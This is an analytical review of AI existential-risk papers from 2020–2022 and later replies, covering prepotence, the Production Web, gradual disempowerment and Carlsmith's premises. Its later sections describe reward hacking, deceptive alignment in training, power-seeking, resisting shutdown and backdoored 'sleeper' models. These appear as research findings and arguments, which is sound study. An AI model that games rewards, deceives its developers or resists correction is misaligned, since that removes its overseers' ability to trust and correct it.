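# Existential risk papers written for machine learning researchers, 2020–2022, and what became of their requests

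## The papers and the field they were written for

Existential risk (x-risk) from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI systems cause human extinction or permanently damage humanity's prospects in some other way. Philosophers and a few computer scientists had written about it for years, mostly in books, essays and online forums. Between May 2020 and the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, a small number of researchers restated the concern in the language of machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. They asked researchers in that field to change what they study, measure and report. The fullest statements are *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, by Andrew Critch and David Krueger (2020), and *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, by Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika (2022).

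Hendrycks and Mazeika define an existential risk as one that can permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential. This includes extinction, and would also include a future in which people survive but permanently lose control of their affairs. Critch and Krueger consider only extinction, because human survival is a relatively concrete outcome that almost everyone agrees is important, whereas discussing global catastrophes in general would involve a great deal of speculation.

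They call their aim existential safety and distinguish it from the safety of the AI products of their day, which they judged too limited in ability and use to threaten humanity. The two can still affect each other. A technique that keeps a self-driving car from killing people may also work for far more powerful systems. If it doesn't, it may give its users a false sense of security. Problems of fairness and accountability, many of which put nobody in immediate physical danger, could also become matters of human survival once AI systems play a large part in running the world.

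### How machine learning research works

Machine learning researchers publish mostly at yearly conferences, the best known being NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Authors submit papers without their names, anonymous reviewers grade them, and the organisers accept a minority. Much of what the reviewers look at is a comparison of scores on benchmarks. A benchmark is a public set of test problems with an agreed way of marking the answers, such as a collection of photographs that a program has to label. A team with a new method runs it on the benchmark and reports whether it beats the best earlier result, which other teams can check. A better score helps a paper through review, and accepted papers bring citations, doctorates and jobs.

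Machine learning moves fast on a problem once someone has found a way to score solutions to it. The field has less use for arguments about machines that nobody has built, because there is nothing to test. Anyone who wanted machine learning researchers to work on existential risk had to find parts of the problem that they could already measure, or persuade them to reward something other than better scores.

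### The silence that ARCHES described

Critch and Krueger open by saying they knew of no technical research agenda, meaning a document that sets out open problems for others to work on, that explicitly discussed existential risk from AI at length. They list five earlier agendas on AI safety, from 2014 to 2018, one of which has "superintelligence" in its title. But they found no technical agenda that explained at any length how humans might go extinct and what its research problems had to do with that.

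They offer four explanations. First, existential safety involves so many people, living and future, that a single researcher can hardly pursue it as a goal. Second, computer scientists did not usually write about the harm their inventions might do. Brent Hecht and colleagues had made the same complaint in 2018, when they proposed that peer reviewers require authors to discuss bad effects as well as good ones. Third, most work that bears on extinction also bears on smaller accidents and on ethics, and authors prefer to write about those smaller problems because they are concrete. Fourth, the idea of AI causing extinction first became popular as science fiction, and later press coverage used the same images, which put some academics off.

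Critch and Krueger present these as possible causes of the silence. They cite literature for each but don't test any. They respond briefly, by inviting others into the discussion, since no one researcher can forecast the matter alone, and by writing openly about risks. They see the overlap with everyday safety problems as an advantage, because it gives people with different worries something to work on together. They propose simply moving past the science fiction.

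Anyone introducing a new paper has an interest in finding a gap for it to fill, so the claim needs some support from elsewhere. The best support for the point about smaller accidents comes from researchers who had chosen the smaller case on purpose. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote about accidents, by which they meant unintended and harmful behaviour that arises from poor design of an AI system. Their running example is a robot that cleans offices:

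- It may knock over a vase because that is the quicker route (a negative side effect).
- Rewarded for seeing no mess, it may switch off its own vision or cover the mess up (reward hacking).
- It should bin a stray sweet wrapper and keep a stray phone, though it can seldom ask the owner (scalable oversight).
- While trying out ways to mop, it must not put the wet mop into an electrical outlet (safe exploration).
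- Habits it learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor (distributional shift, a change between the conditions of training and those of use).

For each problem, the paper suggests experiments that a laboratory could have started that year. Amodei and colleagues knew the more alarming version of the argument, in which a superintelligent agent pursues a badly specified goal, but declined to use it. They wrote that researchers could discuss accidents productively without such scenarios, and that invoking them could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". They still expected the same problems to grow in importance as AI systems took on larger roles in society.

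This suited the field well, because a student could take up any of the five problems without holding an opinion about extinction. But the paper gave readers little help in judging which solutions would matter most if the systems became powerful enough to threaten everyone. Critch and Krueger treat that as a separate research question, asking which of today's safety techniques will still work on far more capable systems.

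### Naming extinction or leaving it out

Later authors faced the same choice as Amodei and colleagues. They could name extinction and risk losing readers who thought of it as a film plot, or leave it out and risk having those readers work on the problems without knowing the main reason to do so.

Critch, of the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, and Krueger, of the Mila institute in Montreal, wrote ARCHES mainly for AI researchers who already had some interest in existential safety. CHAI's announcement (2020) appeared on 30 May, though the text is dated 11 June. ARCHES covers twenty-nine existing research directions, describing how each might help prevent human extinction and how it might backfire. It also introduces the term "prepotence" to describe AI that transforms the world and that people cannot stop, whether or not it is more intelligent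 than they are. Critch and Krueger say their primary goal was not to argue that extinction is likely or that preventing it overrides other ethical concerns. This kept the document focused but limited its reach, since a researcher who doubted the premise would find little in it that addressed the doubt. CHAI's announcement was less guarded, calling the threat from prepotent AI substantial and "arguably inevitable".

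*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* came out in September 2021, written by Dan Hendrycks and Jacob Steinhardt of Berkeley, Nicholas Carlini of Google and John Schulman of OpenAI. Steinhardt and Schulman had both co-written *Concrete Problems*, and the new paper was in part an update of it. It sets out four groups of problems: robustness (withstanding hazards), monitoring (spotting them), alignment (giving systems the right goals) and systemic safety (reducing dangers in the systems' surroundings, such as cyberattacks). The four authors expected most of their readers to be technical machine learning researchers, and they argued from events such readers would recognise. These included the 2010 "Flash Crash", in which automated trading programs briefly wiped about a trillion dollars off the stock market, and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people after the company had cut corners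 on safety to keep up with a competitor.

Hendrycks and colleagues largely leave extinction out of their argument. Their review of earlier agendas describes ARCHES as a commentary on safety research that also discusses cases with multiple stakeholders, but doesn't mention that its subject is existential risk. Something close to existential risk appears only in the last appendix, where they grade each research problem by importance. The highest grade goes to problems where progress would directly reduce the risk of the "more plausible permanent catastrophes".

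Hendrycks later explained the omission. In 2022 he and a co-author published *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a sequence of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where existential risk is often discussed. The sequence recommends that safety researchers adopt the working habits of machine learning, avoid making AI more capable in the name of safety, and pay attention to organisations and incentives as well as algorithms. In the fifth post, which revisits the research problems from the 2021 paper, he and his co-author wrote that the paper was for an academic audience, much of which "would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk". So the omission was deliberate, at least on Hendrycks's part. The post doesn't indicate whether Carlini, Schulman and Steinhardt agreed, and its claim about the audience is a judgement made without measuring what readers thought.

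The choice greatly changed how the two texts treat power-seeking AI. *Unsolved Problems* mentions power-seeking only in passing, as one of several unintended goals that might emerge in AI systems. In the post, Hendrycks and his co-author give it its own heading and the top rating for importance, and they warn that power-seeking systems with the wrong goals could permanently disempower humanity.

*X-Risk Analysis* followed in June 2022 as a supplement to those posts. It is written for safety researchers and anyone assessing research that claims to reduce existential risk. Existential risk is now in the title, but Hendrycks and Mazeika still present it cautiously. They write that some people compare building ever more powerful AI to playing with fire. They call the risk speculative and often thought unlikely, and defend studying it by analogy with the COVID-19 pandemic and with defence planning,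 where people routinely prepare for rare events. The guide has three parts: how engineers in other industries keep dangerous systems safe, how research done now can influence systems that do not exist yet, and how to make AI safer without also making it more capable. An appendix contains the "x-risk sheet", a form on which authors assess how their own paper affects existential risk.

The guide relies on others for the full case that the danger is real. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) gives a long version of that case. Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, finished the report in April 2021 and posted it in June 2022 on the preprint server that machine learning researchers use. He breaks the worry into six premises and gives each a probability, so that a critic can say which one is wrong. He also tries to take account of objections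 raised since machine learning became the leading approach to AI. He explicitly names existential catastrophe, and he first put the chance of one from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%, then raised it to more than 10% in May 2022. A month later, Hendrycks and Mazeika reported "some current estimates in the single digits over the next century". Carlsmith asks nothing of researchers. He says that he does not address how to lower the risk and that he mainly hopes for a more productive debate.

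Machine learning researchers were used to reading papers that tied their claims to published experiments on neural networks, which neither Carlsmith's report nor the books before it did. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) was written to fill that gap. Ngo and colleagues say that earlier writers had mostly argued in abstract terms from classical AI, and that the few who discussed deep learning (the training of large neural networks) had done so informally, with little use of its literature. Their own text is a position paper, which mainly defends a view, and it starts from the training methods that companies were using. The current version also reports some of their own tests. In one, OpenAI's GPT-4 correctly answered 85% of a set of questions about such things as a model's own architecture and training. The paper's language is milder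 than Carlsmith's, referring to "large-scale risks" and to AI systems that might irreversibly undermine human control over the world. Some of the wording may be later than the first version, because Ngo and colleagues have revised the paper since 2022 and the current text discusses systems from 2023.

The gap between a paper and its publicity is widest for *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022), where the wording depended on the intended readers, as it did with Hendrycks. The paper appeared on 29 August 2022 in *AI Magazine*, a journal of the main professional association for AI researchers. It argues that an advanced agent that has to learn its goal from rewards cannot tell from the evidence whether people want the good result that the reward is supposed to mark or just the sending of the reward, and that this will lead the agent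 to interfere with the sending. The published abstract stops there and does not mention extinction. Writing for the general public in The Conversation, Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter opened *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* by saying that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this type would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival. In a prize essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen wrote more bluntly that under the paper's six assumptions such an agent "would cause everyone to die".

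### What the papers asked for

Most of these authors wanted researchers to do something about the danger, whatever they called it. Their main requests were these:

- Study situations in which many people and many AI systems deal with one another, as well as the simpler case of one person giving instructions to one system.
- Borrow concepts and methods from safety engineering, the discipline that keeps aircraft and chemical plants from failing disastrously.
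- Improve safety without improving general capabilities, meaning a model's broad competence, by the same stroke.
- Report the risks of one's own research, in a discussion of side effects or on an x-risk sheet.
- Take up particular technical problems, among them honest AI, the detection of hidden or unexpected behaviour, and agents that do not tamper with their own reward.

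## The 2020 argument: losing control without superintelligence

These requests make sense only if AI research could lead to something capable of killing everyone. ARCHES argues that it could, without assuming that anyone builds a machine smarter than people in every way. Critch and Krueger start from the fact that natural causes have not wiped out humanity in the past 100 centuries. Laplace's law of succession, a rule for estimating the chance of something that has never happened, then gives a 1 in 102 chance, or about 1%, that they will do so in the next century. Critch and Krueger call this use of the rule naive, but they need only the rough conclusion that if people die out this century, the cause will probably be something people did, such as releasing an engineered disease or deploying the wrong kind of AI.

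### Prepotence

Under the paper's definition, an AI system is prepotent if deploying it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, including through the agricultural and industrial revolutions. It must also be true that no group of people alive at the time could stop or reverse the change, even if all of them agreed that it should stop. Redirecting the change doesn't count as stopping it. "AI system" here means any collection of automated decision-making units, whether or not they cooperate and whoever built them, so a whole industry of programs could qualify.

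Critch and Krueger name three capabilities, any one of which might be enough:

- Technological autonomy is the ability to do new science and engineering better than the world's top experts working together. Such a system might build prepotent AI if directed to, or expand its own activities until people could no more contend with them than wild animals can contend with human industry.
- Replication speed matters if machines copy themselves and use up the Earth's resources before people can intervene. A virus can kill a large animal without being more intelligent than the animal, because it only has to get past the immune system.
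- Social acumen is the ability to manipulate nations into giving up control of their resources. The example in ARCHES is the Holocaust, which one man's words did much to bring about.

These examples show that prepotence is possible in principle, and Critch and Krueger claim little more for them. They avoid the usual starting point, "superintelligence", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, because a system could be dangerous with far fewer skills. Bostrom's reasons for thinking a superintelligence unstoppable also seem to assume that it approximates a rational agent, which picks its actions to achieve a goal, and Critch and Krueger wanted an argument that would still hold if AI turned out differently. They succeed better with the virus example than with technological autonomy, because a machine that outperforms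 all the world's scientists at science already comes close to meeting Bostrom's definition.

Prepotent AI is the middle of three nested categories. The broadest is transformative AI, a term from Open Philanthropy that roughly matches the first half of the definition of prepotence. The narrowest is AI that humanity could not survive, which ARCHES calls misaligned prepotent AI (MPAI).

| Category | Effect of deployment | What people could still do |
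|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI | Changes the Earth as much as humanity has | Perhaps stop or reverse the change |
| Prepotent AI | The same, and people cannot stop it | Perhaps steer the change |
| MPAI | The same, and people cannot survive it | Nothing that prevents extinction |

ARCHES also counts it as a deployment when a system moves from one category to the next after its release. It calls a prepotent system "misaligned" only if humanity would not survive it, so a system that kept everyone alive but miserable would not qualify.

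### The Human Fragility Argument

Critch and Krueger link prepotence to extinction with what they call the Human Fragility Argument. People need oxygen, liquid water, complex food and a narrow range of temperature, air pressure and radiation, while machines already operate under the ocean, in space and on Mars. A prepotent system would change the Earth on a large scale, and a change that keeps compounding may eventually remove something we need. Any particular way this could happen is unlikely, they say, but there are many ways, and any one of them would be enough to kill us. They conclude that humans could not survive in most possible future states of the Earth, and that a prepotent system deployed with no effort to make it safe would probably produce one of those states.

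The argument is weakest where it moves from counting possible outcomes to judging how likely they are. Critch and Krueger write that an "arbitrarily generated" prepotent system would most likely be unsurvivable, just as an arbitrarily generated planet would be. But nobody picks AI systems at random. Developers train and test them, discard those that behave badly and hope to sell the rest. Similarly, most ways of arranging steel and glass would fall down, but that tells us little about whether office blocks are safe, because engineers choose from the small share of arrangements that stand.

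Critch and Krueger partly concede this. They say that the danger depends on the distribution from which the system would come, which in turn depends on how much effort people put into safety. They decline to estimate it. Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents" implies that we should expect disaster in any complex system whose parts depend tightly on one another, but research on highly reliable organisations has found hazardous operations that ran for decades without incident. Critch and Krueger end by admitting that, without a rigorous theory of global human safety, it is difficult to tell how much risk a given system poses or how much of that risk further work would remove.

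The argument still supports the narrower claim that human survival isn't the default and has to be among the things developers select for. A company can check whether customers like its product, but it can't run a trial of several decades of unstoppable industrial growth. Engineers learned to build safe offices partly by studying collapses, whereas a prepotent system would allow no second attempt. Critch and Krueger ask why anyone would take that chance when AI that people can stop might also bring great benefits.

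### How people might deploy it

ARCHES sorts the possible mistakes with a decision tree. The first question below with the answer "yes" determines the type of failure.

- Type 1a, uncoordinated development: was there no single team mainly responsible? One group might release a system that lacks some crucial ability, and another might publish an algorithm that the system finds and uses.
- Type 1b, unrecognised prepotence: did the team fail to see that people would be unable to stop the system?
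- Type 1c, unrecognised misalignment: did the team know how powerful the system was but wrongly believe it safe?
- Type 1d, involuntary deployment: did the system get out against the team's wishes, through an accident, a theft or its own actions? This type also covers a safe system that becomes deadly later, for instance because a war has left humanity less able to cope with its effects.
- Type 1e, voluntary deployment: everything else. The developers may be indifferent to human survival, hope to threaten an enemy, or have fallen for a confused moral argument.

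The tree covers every case because its last branch includes whatever the others leave out, so its completeness is not evidence that any branch is likely. It is more useful for identifying remedies. The remedy for type 1d is security, for example, and the remedy for type 1b is a way to recognise dangerous abilities in advance, which is close to the purpose of the capability thresholds in later company policies. Testing may not be enough to recognise these abilities. Critch and Krueger warn that developers who discard systems with visibly dangerous abilities may end up keeping systems whose dangerous abilities don't show, even if no system intends to deceive anyone.

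ARCHES lists four social conditions that would make these failures more likely, without claiming that the list is complete. One is an unsafe race (type 2a), in which competing teams cut back on safety to finish first. Another is impaired discussion (type 2d), which could come from false alarms, party politics, secrecy about dangerous information or the association with science fiction. Critch and Krueger admit that they have no technical research to offer against impaired discussion and suggest that social science might help.

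Type 2c, enfeeblement, means that people grow physically or mentally weaker because AI does things for them or interferes with them. A weakened population might mismanage the dangerous technologies it had inherited. Critch and Krueger propose tracking attention span, numeracy, literacy, working memory and social skills to detect any decline. They add that most research on the health effects of the internet and media has been observational, so cause and effect are hard to establish. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use large language models in practice, treats deferring to an AI model as disempowering when it leaves people with a distorted picture of reality, judgements that aren't really their own, or actions that go against their values, but not as harmful in itself. Somebody could suffer all three effects and still do well on a numeracy test, so the measurements ARCHES proposes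 would miss part of the problem.

### An economy that doesn't need people

ARCHES gives its most fully developed scenario under the remaining condition, economic displacement (type 2b). In this scenario, idealistic founders set up companies run entirely by AI, hoping to make finance, supply chains or manufacturing more open or more efficient. These companies outcompete the ones that people run. Other AI-run companies take over mining, oil drilling and forestry, and supply the rest with raw materials. Eventually some group of these companies can survive and expand by trading only with one another. At that point, people can no longer influence them by refusing to work for them or buy from them.

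At that point the machine economy as a whole could be prepotent even if no single company is. Its waste and demand for resources would endanger people by default, according to the Human Fragility Argument. The leading companies would have to coordinate to provide something like welfare payments and environmental protection, for reasons other than people's economic output. This is a type 1a failure because nobody in particular built the machine economy.

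The objection about selection is somewhat weaker here, because developers may test the software inside each company but no one tests the economy that the companies form. Another gap, which ARCHES discusses only briefly, is that people who have lost their bargaining power may still have governments, courts and armies, and could in principle close the companies down.

Critch addressed the gap on 31 March 2021 in a forum post, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. "Multipolar" means that there are many powerful actors instead of one. The post's main story, the "Production Web", starts with software that helps managers and later replaces them. Companies that automate less fall behind. The automated companies trade faster and faster and switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow, which leaves auditors without a paper trail. Prices fall,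 so regulators who apply competition law by looking for harm to consumers find none. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the companies for their basic needs and cannot shut them down, and farmland, drinking water and oxygen then run out.

Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks that automate to keep up, and the ending stays the same. He calls this kind of process robust and agent-agnostic, like a group walking to a restaurant that still arrives even if the people in front change places or one wanders off. If competition drives the process, fixing or closing one company accomplishes little, because another will take its place. Critch therefore wants work on reducing competitive pressure as well as on making each system safe. He applies the same reasoning to war. Two countries that deter each other with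 threats of annihilation could destroy everyone after a false alarm, whether a computer or a person gives the order to retaliate.

The economic story depends heavily on what the companies are trying to do. In Critch's version, they roughly maximise production, with objectives encoded in software that nobody fully understands. If each company instead did what its shareholders wanted, it could automate everything, trade at full speed and still pay out its profits to people, who could spend them on clean water. The companies might still ruin resources that nobody owns, such as the atmosphere, but that would be an ordinary pollution problem on a huge scale, and governments have sometimes solved those. ARCHES cites the 1987 treaty that banned the chemicals damaging the ozone layer, signed 14 years after scientists discovered the harm.

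In *TASRA*, short for "a Taxonomy and Analysis of Societal-Scale Risks from AI", Critch and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell (2023) place the Production Web in a wider classification of the harm that AI could do to whole societies. Like ARCHES, the paper uses a decision tree. The first question is whether any unified group is responsible. If not, the harm is classified as diffusion of responsibility. Otherwise it is bigger than the creators expected, worse than they expected, a side effect to which they were wilfully indifferent, or the result of weaponisation by criminals or by states. Critch and Russell note that a classification may be complete but useless, such as one that sorts risks by whether the day of the month is a prime number. They chose responsibility because it suggests where to intervene.

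For the Production Web, they propose regulating algorithms as governments regulate food and drugs, and creating an institution to monitor the world's "algorithmic economy" and assess whether people could still shut it down or redirect it. This directly addresses the weak point in the 2020 scenario, but they offer no way to measure whether an economy can be shut down, and say that analysing such systems will require a new technical discipline. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database compiled from existing lists of AI risks, includes the classification among its sources. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) discusses it as earlier work that focused more on stakeholders than on categories of risk.

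### Gradual disempowerment

In January 2025 Krueger returned to the subject with five co-authors in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025), which argues that humanity could permanently lose its influence without any sudden jump in AI's abilities and without any AI system seeking power. According to the paper, economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them deliberately, such as by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy and pay for labour has stayed near 60% for over a century. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate, and a culture that destroys its followers tends to die with them.

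AI could remove this dependence one task at a time, because a company or country that insists on using people would lose to competitors that don't. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result with "rentier states", which get their income from sources such as oil and so need less from their citizens. The usual safeguards may make things worse. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can meet their basic needs, but they depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes.

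Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but lose their say over the direction of the economy and the state. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer afford land, energy or food, because machines use them more profitably. ARCHES had explicitly left out futures in which people survive without flourishing, but Kulveit and colleagues count the permanent loss of influence as an existential catastrophe in itself, with extinction as a plausible further consequence. Their main conclusion therefore doesn't depend on the Human Fragility Argument, though the absolute case uses a similar one.

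ARCHES influenced Kulveit and colleagues, but it was not their only source. They cite it, and say that a risk described in *TASRA* matches theirs. They also cite the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote about self-sufficient networks of automated companies in 2016 and whom Critch credits in his 2021 post. They quote Critch's 2024 estimate of a 50% chance that humanity will gradually hand control of the Earth to AI in a way that ends in extinction, with most of that probability falling between 2030 and 2040. This is a personal judgement, and a striking one because Critch co-wrote ARCHES, which had described how hard the risk was to assess.

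*Gradual Disempowerment* argues from history and economics and reports no experiments on AI. Its suggestions include measuring AI's share of the economy, limiting which decisions AI may make, taxing AI revenue and building AI delegates that represent people's interests. Kulveit and colleagues expect most limits to be stopgaps, since companies and countries would gain by evading them. They write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment.

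### Replies and later work

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a forum reply, puts the danger at about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, though this figure is a guess. It argues that handing decisions to AI could be good if the AI is aligned, because people are often selfish and incompetent, and aligned AI might increase our effective control over events. It adds that people might deal with the problems as they appear.

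Much of this dispute depends on what "aligned" means. An AI system that faithfully serves a company or a ministry may still help push everyone else out, which is what worries Kulveit and colleagues. One that looked after humanity as a whole would not, but nobody knows how to build one or has explained why competing companies would choose it. The reply that people can wait for problems to appear is stronger for absolute disempowerment, where hunger and rising prices would be hard to miss. Relative disempowerment might look like prosperity until people tried to change something and found that they couldn't. Wide ownership of shares could help, but Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which was rich at the start of the industrial revolution and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

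Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises the argument on sociological grounds. He says that all the feedback loops it describes make things worse, and that it assumes society would slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He thinks people would react to what they expected AI to do well before it did it, and that the resulting movements and conflicts could slow, split or reverse the trend. The criticism is partly unfair, since Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people wouldn't notice and coordinate. But they answer mainly by describing how resistance would fail, and Jedlička is right that this needs more support than they give it. He says only that the conflicts would open up more possible futures, and doesn't show that they would turn out well.

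Other recent work accepts the basic idea and tries to sharpen it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats disempowerment as a separate endpoint from extinction, and counts people as disempowered only if they have lost their influence and permanently lost every realistic means of regaining it. Ordinary delegation does not count, because those who delegate can still change the rules. *Memetic Capture* (2026) puts culture at the start of the process because culture is where people form the values by which they govern everything else. It cites social media as evidence that the process is no longer speculative. Recommendation algorithms may well have affected politics, but that is far from showing that people are permanently losing control of their culture.

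The proposed remedies depend on timing. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that governments should tax AI use by the token, the small piece of text that language models process, and should pass the tax before they stop needing their citizens and lose the incentive to do so. It cites oil states as an example, but overstates the case by claiming that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Those countries better illustrate relative disempowerment, because their governments share some of the oil money with citizens but give them little political say.

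*How to Count AIs* (2026), by contrast, proposes giving AI systems a legal form as companies, or "A-corps", which would bring the autonomous corporations of the 2020 scenario closer to reality. In response to the objection that this would hasten disempowerment, it argues that AI will become important to the economy anyway, that governments can redistribute the gains, and that people will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that voting would still give people any control once the state no longer needs their work or taxes.

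## The 2022 arguments: power-seeking and deception learned in training

The Production Web scenario does not require any AI system to have dangerous aims of its own. By contrast, three texts available to machine learning researchers by autumn 2022 (Ngo et al., Carlsmith, and Cohen et al.) place the danger inside a single system and in how developers train it.

Much of this concerns reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions, receives a number called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned a high reward. By 2022 companies were training language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's ratings of the model's answers as the reward.

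### From reward hacking to power-seeking

Ngo and colleagues start from reward hacking, a fault that researchers had already seen. In a 2017 experiment, people trained a program to grasp a ball with a simulated claw, but they could judge its success only by what they saw on a screen. The program learned to hold the claw between the camera and the ball, which looked like grasping. The office robot that covers up the mess is another example of reward hacking.

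The claw program had no information about cameras or judges. Ngo and colleagues expect later models to have what they call situational awareness, meaning knowledge that they are models, of how developers train them and of what the people scoring them believe. In an early example from a footnote in the 2022 version, Ngo asked GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, when people first landed on the Moon and what it should answer if the reviewer was a conspiracy theorist. It chose the answer that nobody had ever landed there. The question practically invited this answer, so the result shows only that GPT-3 could work out what would please such a reviewer, not that it would do so unprompted.

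A model with this kind of knowledge could limit its cheating to cases where it expected nobody to notice. Developers who punished the cheating they caught might then teach it to hide its cheating better.

So far this is only behaviour. By a "goal", Ngo and colleagues mean an outcome that a model represents internally as valuable and plans towards, which need not be the same as the reward. Training tends to favour the goals that go along with high reward most consistently, and they give three reasons why a bad goal might do so:

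- People may make the same mistake on many tasks. If they reward false answers that they find persuasive, a model may learn to aim at being convincing instead of truthful.
- The model may fix on the feedback itself, such as the number a supervisor records. Cohen and colleagues develop this possibility.
- Some things accompany success in most tasks. Many jobs require money or equipment, so training could reinforce a goal of acquiring resources.

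A goal of this kind becomes much more dangerous if it carries over to situations that training didn't cover. Ngo and colleagues give the example of InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained to follow instructions in English and which also followed them in French. They draw a parallel with people, who evolved to seek the approval of those around them and now seek it from millions of strangers online.

The French example supports a hopeful reading equally well, since what spread was obedience. Ngo and colleagues accept that, with luck, good goals might also spread and constrain the bad ones, but they doubt that this would last. Suppose a model has two goals, to be honest and to make as much money as possible. If its concept of honesty differs even slightly from ours, it will count some schemes as honest that we would not, and a model that plans well will find them. This assumes that the model searches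 hard for profit and treats honesty only as a limit on the search. A model that gave as much weight to honesty as to profit might not look for loopholes.

The step from having goals to seeking power rests on Bostrom's older idea of "instrumental convergence", which holds that some intermediate aims help with almost any final goal. These aims include getting resources, winning others over and keeping one's goals unchanged. Even a robot that only fetches coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off before it delivers the coffee. A system with large, long-term goals would have the same reason for much longer.

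Alexander Turner and colleagues gave this a mathematical form in 2021. They define the power of a situation as its average value across a wide range of reward functions, the rules that assign rewards. They prove that, in many environments, the best strategies for randomly chosen reward functions tend to lead to high-power situations. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, raises five challenges to such theorems and applies them to Turner's. One obvious difficulty is that developers don't choose rewards at random, which is similar to the problem with the Human Fragility Argument. Ngo and colleagues cite extensions of the theorem to imperfect strategies and to agents with learned goals. They also cite an experiment in which language models trained to maximise their score in text-based games took the most power-seeking actions.

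A model with a bad long-term goal has a reason to deceive its developers if it understands that it is in training. If it acts on the goal now, training will probably change the goal. If it behaves as the developers want, it keeps the goal and earns their trust, and they are more likely to deploy it. Ngo and colleagues call this deceptive alignment. A model that planned only for the next moment would act on its bad goal at once and get corrected, but one that planned far ahead would earn the same high reward as a model with good goals. Developers therefore couldn't tell from good behaviour in training whether a model's goals were good.

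The evidence for this step is thinner. In a test by Ngo and colleagues, GPT-4 judged with 100% accuracy whether news articles could have been in the text it first learned from. They point out that this isn't the same as distinguishing training from deployment. They also cite a 2024 experiment in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave well in training and badly once the date indicated that they were in use. In the largest models, the bad behaviour often survived safety training. But the researchers had trained it in deliberately, so the experiment is evidence about removing deception and only very weak evidence about whether ordinary training creates it.

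The first version, which Ngo wrote alone in August 2022 while at OpenAI, included none of that evidence. It described an imagined network going through three phases of training. The network would first learn to plan towards various goals, then come to understand its own training, and finally act on its goals where people could no longer supervise it. The current version, written with Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann, drops the phases, makes separate arguments about reward hacking, bad goals and power-seeking, and cites far more experiments.

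The current version is also more careful. In 2022 Ngo wrote that once models understood their training, misaligned goals would consistently lead to the highest reward. The current version gives reasons why this might happen. Ngo also judged in 2022 that most existing systems followed rules of thumb rather than pursuing goals. The current version takes no firm position on them and claims only that goal-directed planning will become much more common.

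### Carlsmith's six premises

Ngo and colleagues give no probability for the whole sequence, but Carlsmith gives one for what he calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. These systems beat the best people at tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or persuasion. They also make plans in pursuit of objectives and understand what gaining power over people would achieve. Carlsmith assigns a probability to each premise on the assumption that the earlier ones are true.

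| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems is possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
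| 5. The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers almost all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The third and fifth premises lower the overall estimate most. On the third, Carlsmith thinks that selecting strongly against visible power-seeking during training might help a lot, and that ordinary testing should reveal many problems unless the system hides them. On the fifth, he notes that a trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which is still far short of humans losing control. People might respond to such a disaster with recalls, laws and treaties. But he also points out that scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, and that decades of clear warnings have not led people to solve climate change.

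Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10% in May 2022 but gave only the new total, so readers can't tell which premises he had changed his mind about. His original estimate varied from about 1% with optimistic values for the premises to about 40% with pessimistic ones, and he admits that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood.

### Does multiplying make the risk look small?

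Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, had criticised this way of estimating as the "multiple stage fallacy". People are reluctant to call anything 98% certain, so each extra premise lowers the product. Six premises at 90% each give 53%, and six at 80% give 26%. People may also estimate the later premises without fully imagining that the earlier ones have come true. If AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, many safeguards have failed, and the chances of recovery may be worse than they seem now. The catastrophe could also happen even if a premise is false, for instance if someone deploys a dangerous system by accident.

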